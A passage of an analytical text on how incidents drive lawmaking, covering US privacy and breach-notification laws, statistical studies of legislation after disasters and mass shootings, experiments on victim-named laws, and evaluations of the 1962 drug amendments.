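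A different scandal prompted that repair. A New Hampshire company, Image Data, had contracted to buy drivers' photographs and personal information from three states, often at a penny a picture, to build a national identity-checking database. Nojeim (2000), in *Statement of Legislative Counsel Gregory T. Nojeim on Drivers' Privacy*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that the company apparently relied on the Act's permitted use for businesses verifying what customers tell them. The states cancelled the sales after a public outcry. Nojeim also said that, as far as his organisation knew, the federal government had never fined a state for breaking the Act.

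The journalists were right that other sources would remain. In October 1999 a stalker named Liam Youens killed Amy Boyer outside her workplace in Nashua, New Hampshire. Like Bardo, he had paid an investigator to find his victim, but this time the address did not come from a motor-vehicle record. Docusearch, an online investigation firm, sold him Boyer's Social Security number and work address. It got the address by having a woman telephone Boyer under a pretext.

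### California's duty to tell people

In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California state data centre and accessed payroll records, including Social Security numbers, for about 265,000 state employees, among them legislators. The state took about a month to notice and roughly two more weeks to tell the people affected. In September Governor Gray Davis signed the first American law requiring notice of data breaches, which took effect in July 2003.

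The law applied to state agencies and to any company doing business in California that held computerised personal information. If an unauthorised person acquired, or probably acquired, a resident's unencrypted data, the holder had to tell the resident "without unreasonable delay". The same rule covered banks, universities and shops, whether the data was taken from a hacked server or a stolen laptop. Companies could avoid sending embarrassing letters by encrypting the data beforehand.

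This law would not have kept the intruder out or helped the state notice him sooner, so it fails the narrow counterfactual test. It addressed the period after the intrusion when employees had not been told and could have been watching their bank accounts. Later studies found that such notices had only a modest effect on identity theft.

Other states paid little attention until February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal information, admitted that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had opened accounts with it and bought people's records. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. After attorneys general in other states asked about their own residents, the company notified more than 100,000 other people. More than twenty states passed notification laws that year, many of them modelled on California's. Alabama and South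 Dakota were the last states to pass one, in 2018. Congress has debated a national version since 2005 without passing one.

Unlike the incidents behind the video and driver laws, the ChoicePoint breach became public because an earlier law forced the company to disclose it, and new laws followed. A duty to disclose also adds to what Kingdon's followers call indicators, since it lets officials count scattered thefts.

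### Objects and duties

The video and driver laws are object-based, meaning they apply because of what a record is or who first collected it. California's breach law is closer to a duty-based rule, which sets out how anyone in a given position must treat the people who could be harmed.

Rules tied to a particular object draw increasingly arbitrary lines as technology changes. The video law has outlasted video shops, partly because it also covers "similar audio visual materials", but it now protects a record of the clip someone watched and not of the article they read beside it, a distinction unrelated to privacy. The driver law still protects the address in a licensing database, while websites sell the same address from other sources. The breach law, by contrast, covers cloud servers without courts having to stretch its wording, though its drafters had never heard of them.

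The breach law also contains a list of what it covers, which weakens the contrast. The original version covered a name combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a financial account number with its access code. California later had to add medical information, online passwords and biometric data such as fingerprints, though it could do so without rewriting the duty to notify. The general wording needed repair as well. After more than twenty years of argument over what counted as unreasonable delay, California set a 30-day deadline, which took effect at the start of 2026.

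General language also makes exemptions easy to widen. The Privacy Act of 1974 barred federal agencies from using personal information for a new purpose without consent, but it allowed "routine uses". In 1988 the Senate committee working on the video law complained that officials had interpreted that phrase so broadly that it undercut the whole act. The committee therefore defined the "ordinary course of business" in the video law as four activities and nothing else. The driver law is much looser. It exempts any government agency "carrying out its functions", and most of the trouble with the law has come through such exemptions.

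So a rule should last longest if its scope is general and its exceptions are specific. Enforcement also matters. The video law is still in use largely because customers can sue for a fixed sum, a remedy the committee included because the 1974 Act had none.

Courts can write duty-based rules too. After Boyer's family sued Docusearch, the New Hampshire Supreme Court held in 2003 that an investigator who sells information about someone must take reasonable care not to expose that person to a foreseeable risk of harm, including stalking. That rule covers the Tucson agency's conduct more directly than the federal exemption does, because it applies whether the information came from a licence record, a pretext phone call or a web search. But it binds only New Hampshire, and a jury considers it after someone has been hurt.

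Narrow rules are much easier to pass. Congress passed a statute about fourteen months after Bork's list was published, but it has still not enacted the general duty of confidentiality that the commission recommended in 1977.

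## Statistical studies of whether disasters lead to laws

The histories of Elixir Sulfanilamide, the Colgan crash and Judge Bork's videos all end in a statute, so they cannot show how often a law follows an incident. To measure that, researchers have to choose incidents by a rule that does not depend on what legislators did next, then count how many were followed by a law.

### How an event study works

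An event study measures an outcome before and after a set of sudden events. Studies of lawmaking usually add a comparison group, a design economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose one state's legislators introduce 16 gun bills in an ordinary year and 22 in the year after a mass shooting. If states without a shooting went from 16 bills to 20 over the same period, perhaps because of an election, four of the six extra bills would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is two bills.

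The calculation includes shootings that no legislation followed, and bills that legislators introduced when there had been no shooting. But the researcher has to assume that legislation in states with and without shootings would have followed parallel trends if the shootings had not happened, and that nothing else caused both the shootings and the laws. These assumptions are most plausible when the timing of the event is close to random.

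Event studies that compare states miss the effect of a disaster that changes laws all over the country, because the comparison states change too and subtracting their change removes it. They are therefore better at measuring ordinary disasters than the rare ones that everybody remembers.

### Congress after five environmental disasters

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, studied votes in the US House of Representatives after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the 1984 Union Carbide gas leak in Bhopal, India, the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He took 380 votes from 1973 to 2002 from the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group that picks each year's important votes and labels the pro-environment side. Fifteen of the votes came soon after one of the disasters and dealt with the same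 subject. Kahn compared each representative's votes on those fifteen with their votes on other environmental bills in the same year.

Congressional attention rose and fell much as Kingdon's policy window predicts. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in hearings during the Congress sitting at the time of the accident, and three times during the Congress that met eight years later. More surprisingly, representatives were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on a disaster-linked bill than on other environmental bills that year. They were also 2.1 points more likely to be absent, from a usual rate of 9.8 percent. Kahn suspects that some opponents preferred to miss the vote while the public was watching.

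Kahn attributes the drop to more demanding bills, because after a disaster the members who care most about the environment write the legislation and ask for more than they normally would. He could not measure how strict each bill was, so he looked at who sponsored it. Sponsors of ordinary environmental bills had taken the pro-environment side in 56.9 percent of their own votes, compared with 72.7 percent for sponsors of disaster-linked bills. In the years with sponsor data, the drop was 3.3 points, but it shrank to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, once he controlled for the sponsor's record. In a UCLA news release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, he said that such disasters "polarize the Congress" rather than unite it.

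A sponsor's record is a rough proxy, but the content of the votes supports the same conclusion. After Three Mile Island, the House rejected a proposal to stop licensing nuclear plants in states without an approved evacuation plan, by 235 votes to 147. It also rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits, by 254 to 135. It passed a milder amendment requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report on which reactors met its safety rules, by 217 to 161.

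The choice of votes probably accounts for some of the result as well. The League generally leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agreed. After Three Mile Island, for instance, the House voted 350 to 10 for more money for on-site inspectors, and that vote is missing from the sample. If disasters produce more of these lopsided votes than ordinary years do, Kahn's data understate how much legislators agree after a disaster. Some of the fifteen votes were also only loosely connected to the disaster. One concerned the Clinch River breeder reactor, which the Carter administration had already been trying to stop for three years.

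Support varied widely around the average. Representatives were 15.1 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills, and 27 points less likely on bills that followed Chernobyl. Members from the Northeast became more supportive on Love Canal and Bhopal, while southern members became less supportive on everything except Love Canal. Support for disaster-linked bills was higher among liberals than conservatives, and among members who took little campaign money from corporations. There were only five disasters and fifteen votes, so each of these differences is based on a few bills.

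In 1975 and again in 1987, the House voted on similar proposals to make nuclear companies liable for more of the damage from an accident. The Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents happened between the two votes. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting more liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. But public support for building more nuclear plants had fallen after Three Mile Island, from 57 percent in the month before the accident to 46 percent a month after it, according to polls that Kahn cites.

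Kahn is explicit that disasters did not reduce regulation, and the House passed its oil spill bill in 1989 by 375 votes to 5 after a day of close votes on its details. The finding is about individual votes, and it suggests that the fight after a disaster is mostly over how far the law should go.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings suit an event study better than oil spills do, because there are far more of them and their timing within a state is hard to predict. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, listed 169 American mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. They counted incidents in which someone shot and killed at least four people, excluding gang crime and family killings. They also collected all 20,409 state gun bills from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. Using the method described above, they compared states that had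 a shooting in the previous year with states that had none.

A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills in that state the following year, or two to three extra bills. The estimate is not very precise, since the standard error in later conference slides on the study is consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 1 percent to about a third. In the same slides, the estimated effect of each death in a mass shooting is roughly 125 times that of a death in an ordinary gun homicide. The slides present this as a rough calibration because ordinary homicides are not random in the way mass shootings are, but the gap is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters. Public mass shootings caused about 0.1 percent of American gun deaths in the years studied.

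The team hired people to read a summary of each new law and say whether it tightened or loosened gun control. The readers did not know the state or the party in power. Two people read each summary, and this analysis used only the laws that both put in the same category, 37 percent of the total.

The effect of mass shootings on gun legislation depended on which party controlled the legislature. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* reports figures from the version of the study published in 2020. After a shooting, Republican legislatures introduced 50 percent more gun bills and enacted 120 percent more laws that loosened gun control. Democratic legislatures introduced 11 percent more gun bills, which was not a statistically significant rise. The researchers found no significant change under either party in the number of laws that tightened gun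 control.

The margin of error on the 120 percent estimate runs from about 34 to 270 percent. States enacted, on average, fewer than one law a year that the readers could classify as tightening or loosening, so the increase probably amounts to about one extra loosening law in the year after a shooting. The readers' categories are also a poor measure of how much each law mattered.

The worst shootings may be an exception. In the 2019 version, laws tightening gun control increased after shootings with ten or more deaths, under both parties, but that result rests on only 11 cases. Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland in 2018. Within a month its Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle, and the next year it allowed teachers to carry guns.

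A shooting therefore works as a focusing event but does not determine the content of the law. Each party already has proposals it regards as the remedy, and the attention helps whichever party can pass its own. Luca and colleagues suggest that Republicans responded more because their voters cared more about the issue and gun-rights groups were better organised. If so, the pattern could change as the groups' relative strength changes, and there are signs that it has. Gun-control campaigners have raised much more money since the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, and in 2020 states passed 42 laws that tightened gun control and 14 that loosened it, according to the UCLA article.

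### Individual legislators

The number of bills can rise without any legislator changing their mind. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings*, Chen and Kappelman (2026) scored 14,585 state legislators on gun policy for each year from 2011 to 2022. They based the scores on the legislators' votes and on ratings of more than 15,000 bills by the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group. They then followed 90 legislators whose districts had one of 53 mass shootings and compared them with legislators whose districts never had one.

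The shootings had almost no effect on the scores. The estimated change was 0.024, compared with a standard deviation of 0.732, which measures how widely legislators differ. The margin of error rules out an average shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Results were similar for both parties, for school shootings, and for shootings with nine or more victims.

After the Sandy Hook shooting, John McKinney, the Republican state senator for the area, moved sharply toward gun control and helped pass Connecticut's strict new law. News reports presented this as a response to the tragedy in his district, and perhaps it was. But Chen and Kappelman found shifts as large as his about equally often among legislators who had no shooting in their districts, so his case is not strong evidence that shootings change votes.

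Their measure would probably miss much of any shift toward gun control by a whole legislature, because it scores legislators by comparing them with one another and then rescales each state's scores every year against a separate measure of general ideology. So the study is good evidence that having the shooting in one's own district makes little difference, but weaker evidence that shootings don't move legislatures as a whole.

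The two gun studies are fairly consistent with each other. Votes can stay the same while laws change because the majority's leaders decide which bills come to a vote, and after a shooting they can bring forward more of their own. Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators who had shootings in their districts. One, a Republican, said the party had warned that defending the seat would cost a million dollars for every tweet about gun control. The researchers could not confirm this, though the legislator posted nothing about gun proposals for the next 181 days.

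*Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, 2019) reached a different result. It studied members of Congress between 1989 and 2014 and found that those whose districts a hurricane had hit were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation the following year, and the change lasted. They also lost votes at the next election. The members who responded most had safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records, which suggests that disasters change the behavior of members who can take the political risk or who already favored regulation. Kahn's account of who writes bills after a disaster is similar.

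### Disasters and policy across countries

American party politics might explain all of this, so evidence from other countries is useful. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tests the "disaster-reform hypothesis", that repeated or severe disasters push governments to prepare better. It uses the grades, from 1 to 5, that governments gave their own progress on 22 tasks in reducing disaster risk under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement. For 85 countries, the study compares the change in grades between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards of the first period. It measures those hazards against each country's own long-run average, because a flood that is routine in one country may be extraordinary in another.

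The correlation between disasters and reported progress was very weak and slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Most governments reported progress, but those with an unusually bad run of disasters reported no more than the others. Japan and Chile both suffered losses far above their averages. Chile's average grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change, even though the first period included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

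The study is correlational, with some controls, and its outcome measure is how governments grade themselves. An official who has just watched the warning system fail may grade it more harshly, even if the government is improving it. The grades can also miss new laws altogether, such as the one that replaced Japan's nuclear regulator in 2012. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong, automatic link between disasters and reform, but poor evidence about any single country.

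*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) offers a reason why attention might not lead to policy, based mainly on a mathematical model. In the model, the chance of a climate disaster depends on a hidden hazard level, which voters overestimate when they have just lived through a disaster. They therefore want more spending on cutting emissions, which would lower the chance of another disaster. But the disaster has also destroyed a share of the country's output. If output falls from 100 to 90 and rebuilding takes 8, the government has 82 left for everything else, so each unit it spends on cutting emissions requires a greater sacrifice elsewhere. Climate policy weakens whenever this loss of resources outweighs the extra demand from voters.

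In the model, more severe disasters raise the stakes but also destroy more, so beyond some point a worse disaster can produce less policy. Voters who already think another disaster is very likely may also see less value in slightly reducing the chance. These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

Galanis and colleagues include a small event study to motivate their model, and they say it does not test the model. In 1990 a series of storms hit western Europe, and four countries (Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) had far more climate-related disasters than usual. Over the next decade these four passed fewer climate mitigation laws than twelve neighbouring countries. Neither group had passed any in the 1980s, so the 1980s figures cannot show whether the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the disasters.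 Counting laws also gives a carbon tax, such as the one Denmark introduced in 1992, the same weight as a minor statute.

### Company scandals, a less partisan subject

Accounting rules are a closer comparison for technology law than gun laws are, because they seldom decide which party people vote for. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) covers corporate scandals and accounting regulation in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. It tests whether scandals help to forecast later regulation, and whether regulation helps to forecast later scandals. ECGI's summary of the work counts more than 2,000 scandals.

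Scandals tended to come before regulation, which fits the idea that regulators react, but more regulation also tended to come before more scandals. Hail and colleagues suggest that the rules may not have worked, that they may have had side effects, or that people need an explicit rule before they can call something a scandal. The last explanation resembles what happened with ChoicePoint, whose breach became public because California already required notice. Showing that one thing predicts another is weaker evidence of cause than an event study, since something else, such as a stock market boom, could bring both scandals and rules. Still, this is the only one of these studies in which incidents regularly precede new rules over a long period and across many countries.

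### What carries over to technology law

An AI disaster would probably also draw more attention from legislators. Hearings increased after environmental disasters and bills increased after shootings, and neither effect seems specific to oil or guns. The 15 percent increase in gun bills can't be used to predict the size of the response to an AI disaster, because it was measured in state legislatures that together already handle hundreds of gun bills a year.

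The finding that the party in power decides a law's direction applies only when the parties want opposite things. After a crib collapses or an airliner crashes, hardly any legislator proposes looser crib standards or less pilot training. The House passed its 2007 product safety bill and its amended 2026 aviation bill with almost no opposition. In these fields legislators dispute how strict the law should be and who pays, so Kahn's result about demanding bills is a better guide than the gun results. The broader lesson from guns, that attention helps those who already have a proposal and the means to pass it, does fit technology law. Kefauver's staff used the attention to thalidomide this way.

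By the fifty-third shooting, state legislators had little left to learn from another, so it is not surprising that their votes stayed the same. Legislators can learn much more from the first serious failure of a new technology, which may also come before the parties have taken sides. These differences are a reason for caution in applying the gun results to Congress after the AI warnings of September 2026.

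The resource squeeze in Galanis and colleagues' model matters less for most technology incidents, because a leak of personal records or a faulty ignition switch does not destroy a tenth of a country's output. A small agency may still have to choose between handling a recall and writing new rules.

The method is also harder to apply to technology. A shooting happens in one state, so researchers can compare that state with others, but Firestone tyres were sold in every state. Researchers would have to compare countries, or compare products that failed with similar products that did not, and they would need a list of failures that includes those that led to no law. The NTSB's aviation accident reports come closest to such a list.

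## Studies of laws named after victims

Event studies can show whether an incident led to more laws, but they can't separate the effect of the victim's story from everything else that happened. Researchers can test the story's effect more directly by showing people the same bill and telling only some of them, chosen at random, about the victim. *The Power of Victim Narrative* (Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with more than 670 participants in all.

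### The same bill with and without a victim

In the first experiment, 112 university students read a bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. Half also read about Rosemary, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after weeks in solitary. Everyone who read her story approved the bill, compared with 73 percent of the others, according to ScienceBlog's *Victim-Named Laws Win More Votes Whether the Policy Works or Not*.

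Misunderstanding explains some of that gap. About 15 students in the group without the story voted no, and several of them had misread the bill as promoting solitary confinement, which they opposed. Nobody who read about Rosemary made that mistake, so the story made the bill clearer for some readers.

The second experiment asked 194 adults from an online panel about a bill requiring people on parole to wear drug and alcohol monitors. The bill was based on Tennessee's Amelia's Law, named after Amelia Keown, a 16-year-old killed by an intoxicated driver who had recently been paroled. It won 79 percent approval with the victim's story and 62 percent without it. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error puts the gap between roughly 4 and 30 points. *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the effect remained after accounting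 for participants' views on bodily autonomy and on whether existing laws were too harsh.

Some people who read only the bill worried about its cost and practicality, but nobody who read Amelia's story raised either point. The worry was reasonable. A year after Tennessee's legislature unanimously passed the real law, the state had not yet enforced it because the responsible departments had no monitors.

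A third experiment tested a victim's name and her story separately. Each of 365 students read the bill with the name in its title, with the story, with both, or with neither. The story raised approval substantially. Approval was slightly higher with the name alone, but the difference was not statistically significant on the main measures.

### Does sympathy explain it?

The researchers suspected that stories work by making people feel sorry for the victim. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which checks whether the story increased sympathy and whether differences in sympathy account for the differences in votes. In the second experiment, both were true. In the third, the story again increased sympathy, but sympathy did not account for the extra votes.

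The order of the questions weakens even the positive result. Participants voted first and described their feelings afterwards, according to *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), a news release from Reed's university, UTEP. Someone who had just approved Amelia's bill might report more sympathy to match the vote. The release also quotes Reed as saying that sympathy "often drives approval", which is a stronger claim than the third experiment supports.

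Stories could raise approval in other ways. Rosemary's story made the bill easier to understand. A story may also imply that the bill would have worked, since readers will probably assume that a bill responding to a death would have prevented it. None of the three experiments tested this, but it would explain why doubts about practicality disappeared. Reed suggests a remedy that addresses this assumption, in which sponsors might have to show before a vote that the bill passes what amounts to the counterfactual test or would reduce similar harm.

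### Which victim

In August 2020 the polling firm YouGov gave each of 1,000 American adults one of nine descriptions of a bill with harsh new penalties for using a hand-held phone while driving. Socia (2022), in *Driving Public Support*, chose distracted driving because people have opinions about it but do not automatically want the harshest punishment, as they tend to with sex crimes. One description presented the bill as a response to recent accidents. The other eight named it after a pedestrian killed by a driver who was checking email. The victim was Latisha, Trisha, DeShawn or Shawn Davis, and either a child or an adult. Latisha and DeShawn were African American, and Trisha and Shawn were white.

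Roughly 51 percent of readers strongly supported the bill when it had a victim's name, compared with 39 percent when it did not (an odds ratio of 1.61). Readers of the named versions also favored penalties that were harsher by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The penalty options ranged from a $100 fine to a year with a "DISTRACTED DRIVER" sticker on the rear windshield.

Socia had expected a white girl to win the most support and an African American man the least, because criminologists describe young white women and girls as the public's "ideal victim". But only Latisha as a woman or girl and DeShawn as a boy raised strong support significantly above the unnamed version. Strong support was lowest for adult Trisha, 23 points below adult Latisha, and the victim's age made no significant difference. For punishment, only adult Latisha and Shawn at either age made a difference.

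The survey took place during the protests over police killings of Black Americans, and Socia thinks the protests probably influenced the answers. Only about 110 people read each version, so the comparisons between particular victims are much less reliable than the estimate of the overall effect.

The overall effect combines name and story, because only the named versions described a particular death. Reed's third experiment suggests that the story accounted for most of the effect. But all eight victims died in the same way, so the gap between Latisha and Trisha must come from who readers thought the victim was. A name may have little effect by itself but still matter when readers infer the victim's race or sex from it.

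### The title alone

Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022), in *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, varied only the titles of bills. Their 524 online participants each read three bills: one against racial bias in police facial recognition, one to stop pandemic closures of churches, and one to make it easier to adopt children who had lost their parents to opioids. Each bill's title was a number, its sponsors' surnames, an acronym or a victim's name. The facial-recognition bill, for instance, could be H.R.12B, the May-Smith Act, the FREE Act or DeMarcus's Law.

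Victims' names did not make the bills more popular. Across the three bills, right-leaning participants gave an average of 6.53 out of 10 to those with a victim's name and 6.54 to those with a number. Left-leaning participants' averages for the four kinds of title were all between 6.37 and 6.58. Only one of the six combinations of bill and political leaning showed a significant difference. Right-leaning readers gave the church bill 8.5 as the SPIRIT Act and 6.4 as Reverend Tim's Law. The paper's abstract describes this as a shift "from a six to a nine", which overstates the 2.1-point difference. The result could easily be chance, because the SPIRIT group had only 21 people and the other five combinations showed no effect.

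The titles did affect memory. After a 90-second word search, 77 percent of participants remembered the facial-recognition bill's title if it was the acronym, 60 percent if it was the victim's name, 41 percent if it was the sponsors' names, and 24 percent if it was the bill's number. The more memorable titles did not help participants remember what the bill did.

In an earlier experiment by Brian Christopher Jones, Scottish graduate students gave higher approval to bills with personal titles. But as Sheppard and colleagues point out, his descriptions of those bills also explained the names, so participants learned some of the story behind them.

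*Ripping Yarn* (Gooch, 2018) is harder to reconcile with Reed's third experiment, because Gooch concluded that a named person mattered more than the narrative. In his study of Social Security reform, a story about a named individual and a story about a generic group both increased support for reform, mostly among people who shared the storyteller's party. Only the story about a named person improved opinions of the storyteller among supporters of both parties. If that result holds more widely, a politician can gain from talking about a named victim even when the name doesn't increase support for the bill.

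In 2019 South Carolina's state senators banned themselves from naming bills after people or animals, to keep emotion out of policymaking. These experiments suggest the ban will achieve little, since a sponsor can still tell the victim's story in committee, on the floor and to reporters.

### Where federal named laws came from

Fanarraga searched the legislative record for evidence of how often legislators use a victim to pass something they already wanted, which an experiment cannot show. She included only federal laws that were named after someone who had suffered a harm and were meant to prevent or deal with that harm. This excluded the many acts that name post offices or award medals. Using a Yale Law School database, an earlier scholarly list and web searches, she found 47 such laws enacted between 1990 and 2019. They were named after 63 people, including Danny Keysar, and three-quarters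 of the 63 were white.

She compared three explanations. Under the first, "honoring the victim", Congress responds to a campaign by the family with a law that is meant to work. Under the second, "exploitative law-passing", a sponsor attaches a well-known victim to a bill that serves the sponsor's own agenda. Under the third, "pure symbolism", legislators want to be seen acting and do not expect the law to change much.

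Victims or their families had campaigned for legislation in 71 percent of cases, which was the evidence for the honoring explanation. Some laws fitted the symbolic explanation, such as the Joshua Omvig Veterans Suicide Prevention Act, which ordered a program but authorized no money for it. But 26 of the 47 laws had earlier failed in Congress as bills with the same or very similar text and no victim's name. In three cases the first bill came before the victim was harmed. Representative Ron Klink, for example, introduced a bill on internet pharmacies in 1999, two years before 18-year-old Ryan Haight died of an overdose of Vicodin he had bought online. Fanarraga concludes, mainly from these earlier bills, that most named laws serve existing agendas.

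Her counts don't fully support that conclusion. A bill first introduced without a victim's name may still have been a response to the victim's death. Aimee's Law began as the No Second Chances for Murderers, Rapists, or Child Molesters Act of 1998, but a paroled murderer had killed Aimee Willard in 1996, so her death may have inspired the unnamed version too. Only the three bills that predate the victims' deaths show that the idea came first. Even then, the idea may suit the victim's case. The Haight Act barred online pharmacies from supplying controlled drugs without a valid prescription, which is how Haight had obtained his, and a sponsor who saw the danger before anyone died was not necessarily exploiting him.

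In one of the three cases, the death led Congress to go further than earlier bills had proposed. Bills in 2009 and 2011 would have set up a pilot program to test pepper spray for federal prison officers. After an inmate killed Officer Eric Williams in 2013, Congress skipped the pilot and required the Bureau of Prisons to issue the spray.

Fanarraga's figures on timing are firmer and suggest that the slow passage of the Keysar, Baker and Gulbransen laws was not unusual. On average, nearly five years passed between the harm and the first bill with the victim's name. The average was still 3.7 years without Emmett Till, who was murdered in 1955 and had a law named after him in 2008. The final bills then took 286 days to become law, compared with 213 for federal laws in general. But some bills came quickly, such as the one that named Megan Kanka 13 days after her murder.

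She also took the large number of these laws passed in election years as a sign of political motives. But every even-numbered year is both a federal election year and the second half of a two-year Congress, when most laws pass anyway.

### From approval to votes

Fanarraga suggests that a victim's name raises a bill's chances. The 26 bills that passed with a name after failing without one don't establish this, because she studied only laws that passed. About one bill in twenty becomes law, and sponsors often reintroduce failed bills, so many laws without a victim's name probably had failed predecessors too. Measuring the effect of a name would require following all the bills that failed once and comparing those reintroduced with a name to those reintroduced without one, which nobody seems to have done.

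The survey experiments cannot supply the missing evidence, because approving a bill in a survey is different from voting on it in a legislature. Participants read a short description, heard from no opponents and did not have to pay for the policy. The bills Reed used were fairly popular even without a story, and a story might have less effect on support for a bill that divides the parties. Legislators also have staff who check the text and hear from lobbyists who point out the costs.

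But survey participants also answer in private, so they don't feel the pressure to hide doubts that Kuran and Sunstein describe. A legislator who opposes a bill may have to vote against it on the record with the victim's parents in the gallery. The experiments could therefore understate the effect on legislators as easily as overstate it.

Most of the people involved in federal lawmaking whom Jones interviewed thought that a bill's title could affect whether it passed. Senator Tom Harkin told Roll Call in *Putting a Face on a Bill* (2011) that the story of Ryan White, a teenager who contracted AIDS from a blood transfusion, had been critical to passing the 1990 law that pays for AIDS care. In the same article, the civil liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate complained that naming a bill after a victim favors legislation that is "not well thought through". Harkin was a supporter describing a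 success, though, and a name does not always work. Kristen's Act, named after a student who vanished in San Francisco, funded searches for missing adults. Congress passed it in 2000 but had not renewed it by the time of the article.

Public approval can still affect votes indirectly. In a field experiment that Sheppard and colleagues cite, state legislators who received data on their constituents' opinions were more likely to vote in line with those opinions. A story that raises approval by 17 points could therefore change some votes if pollsters tell respondents the story and legislators see the results. A poll on the AI measure known as Adam's Law could give quite different results depending on whether the question mentioned Adam. For bills that hardly anyone opposes, such as most product safety laws, extra approval matters less than getting a committee to take up the bill. The memory results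 suggest that a victim's name could help with that.

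## Studies of whether the laws reduced harm

Supporters of a law passed after a disaster usually judge whether it saved lives by comparing deaths before and after it took effect. That comparison makes almost any such law look more effective than it is.

### Why a fall in deaths proves little

Suppose fires from portable heaters kill about 20 people a year in some country, and the figure is falling by 5 percent a year as old heaters wear out. Then 32 people die in one bad year, including a family of five whose heater tipped over. The legislature passes a law requiring new heaters to switch off when they tip. In the year it takes effect, three years later, 14 people die, and the sponsor announces that the law has cut deaths by 56 percent.

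Most of that drop would have happened anyway. The year after an unusually bad one is usually better (regression to the mean), and a return to the average of 20 accounts for 12 of the 18 fewer deaths. The existing trend would have brought 20 down to about 17, which accounts for three more. Chance could explain the remaining three, since a yearly count that averages 17 commonly varies by four in either direction.

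Even those three may not be due to the law. Manufacturers may have fitted the switch soon after the fire because they feared lawsuits, much as many car makers fitted rear cameras years before the American rule required them. If they fitted it because they expected the law, then the law did have an effect, but a comparison that starts when the law takes effect will miss it.

A comparison group, like the one in the studies of gun bills, helps with all of this. Here it has to be a place or product the law does not cover. If the harm is very rare, researchers may also have to measure something more common that they expect to be related to it.

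### Peltzman on the 1962 drug amendments

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to add up the effects of an incident-driven law, the 1962 amendments that required companies to prove their drugs were effective. He had to estimate how many new drugs the law had prevented, what those drugs would have been worth, and how much patients had saved by not buying ineffective ones.

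Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model in which companies introduced more drugs as the market for them grew. He then forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He estimated that they had cut the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

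A drop in new drugs need not be a loss if the missing ones did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if sales claims had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would have started high and then fallen as doctors learned how well it worked. He compared demand at launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962.

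Peltzman then put a value on the effects using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. According to Seidman's summary in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), patients gained about $100 million a year from buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year, which he compared to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

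The first step is the weakest, because other things also changed after 1962. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and companies more afraid for their reputations. He said new drugs would have become scarcer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Studies of any incident-driven law have this problem, because the incident changes behaviour directly as well as through the law.

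Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison group. British firms faced the same scientific difficulties and fears after thalidomide. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced per million 1963 dollars of research spending.

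| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |

American research productivity fell about sixfold between the first and last periods, while British productivity fell almost threefold without an effectiveness rule. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the amendments account for the remaining factor of about two. In fuller calculations, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the amendments raised the cost per new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This is probably an underestimate, since Britain also tightened its rules somewhat and British firms had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. But the British figures include only two years before the amendments.

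The law slowed the development of new drugs, though by much less than a before-and-after comparison suggests. Whether this harmed patients depends on how good the missing drugs would have been, which is harder to determine.

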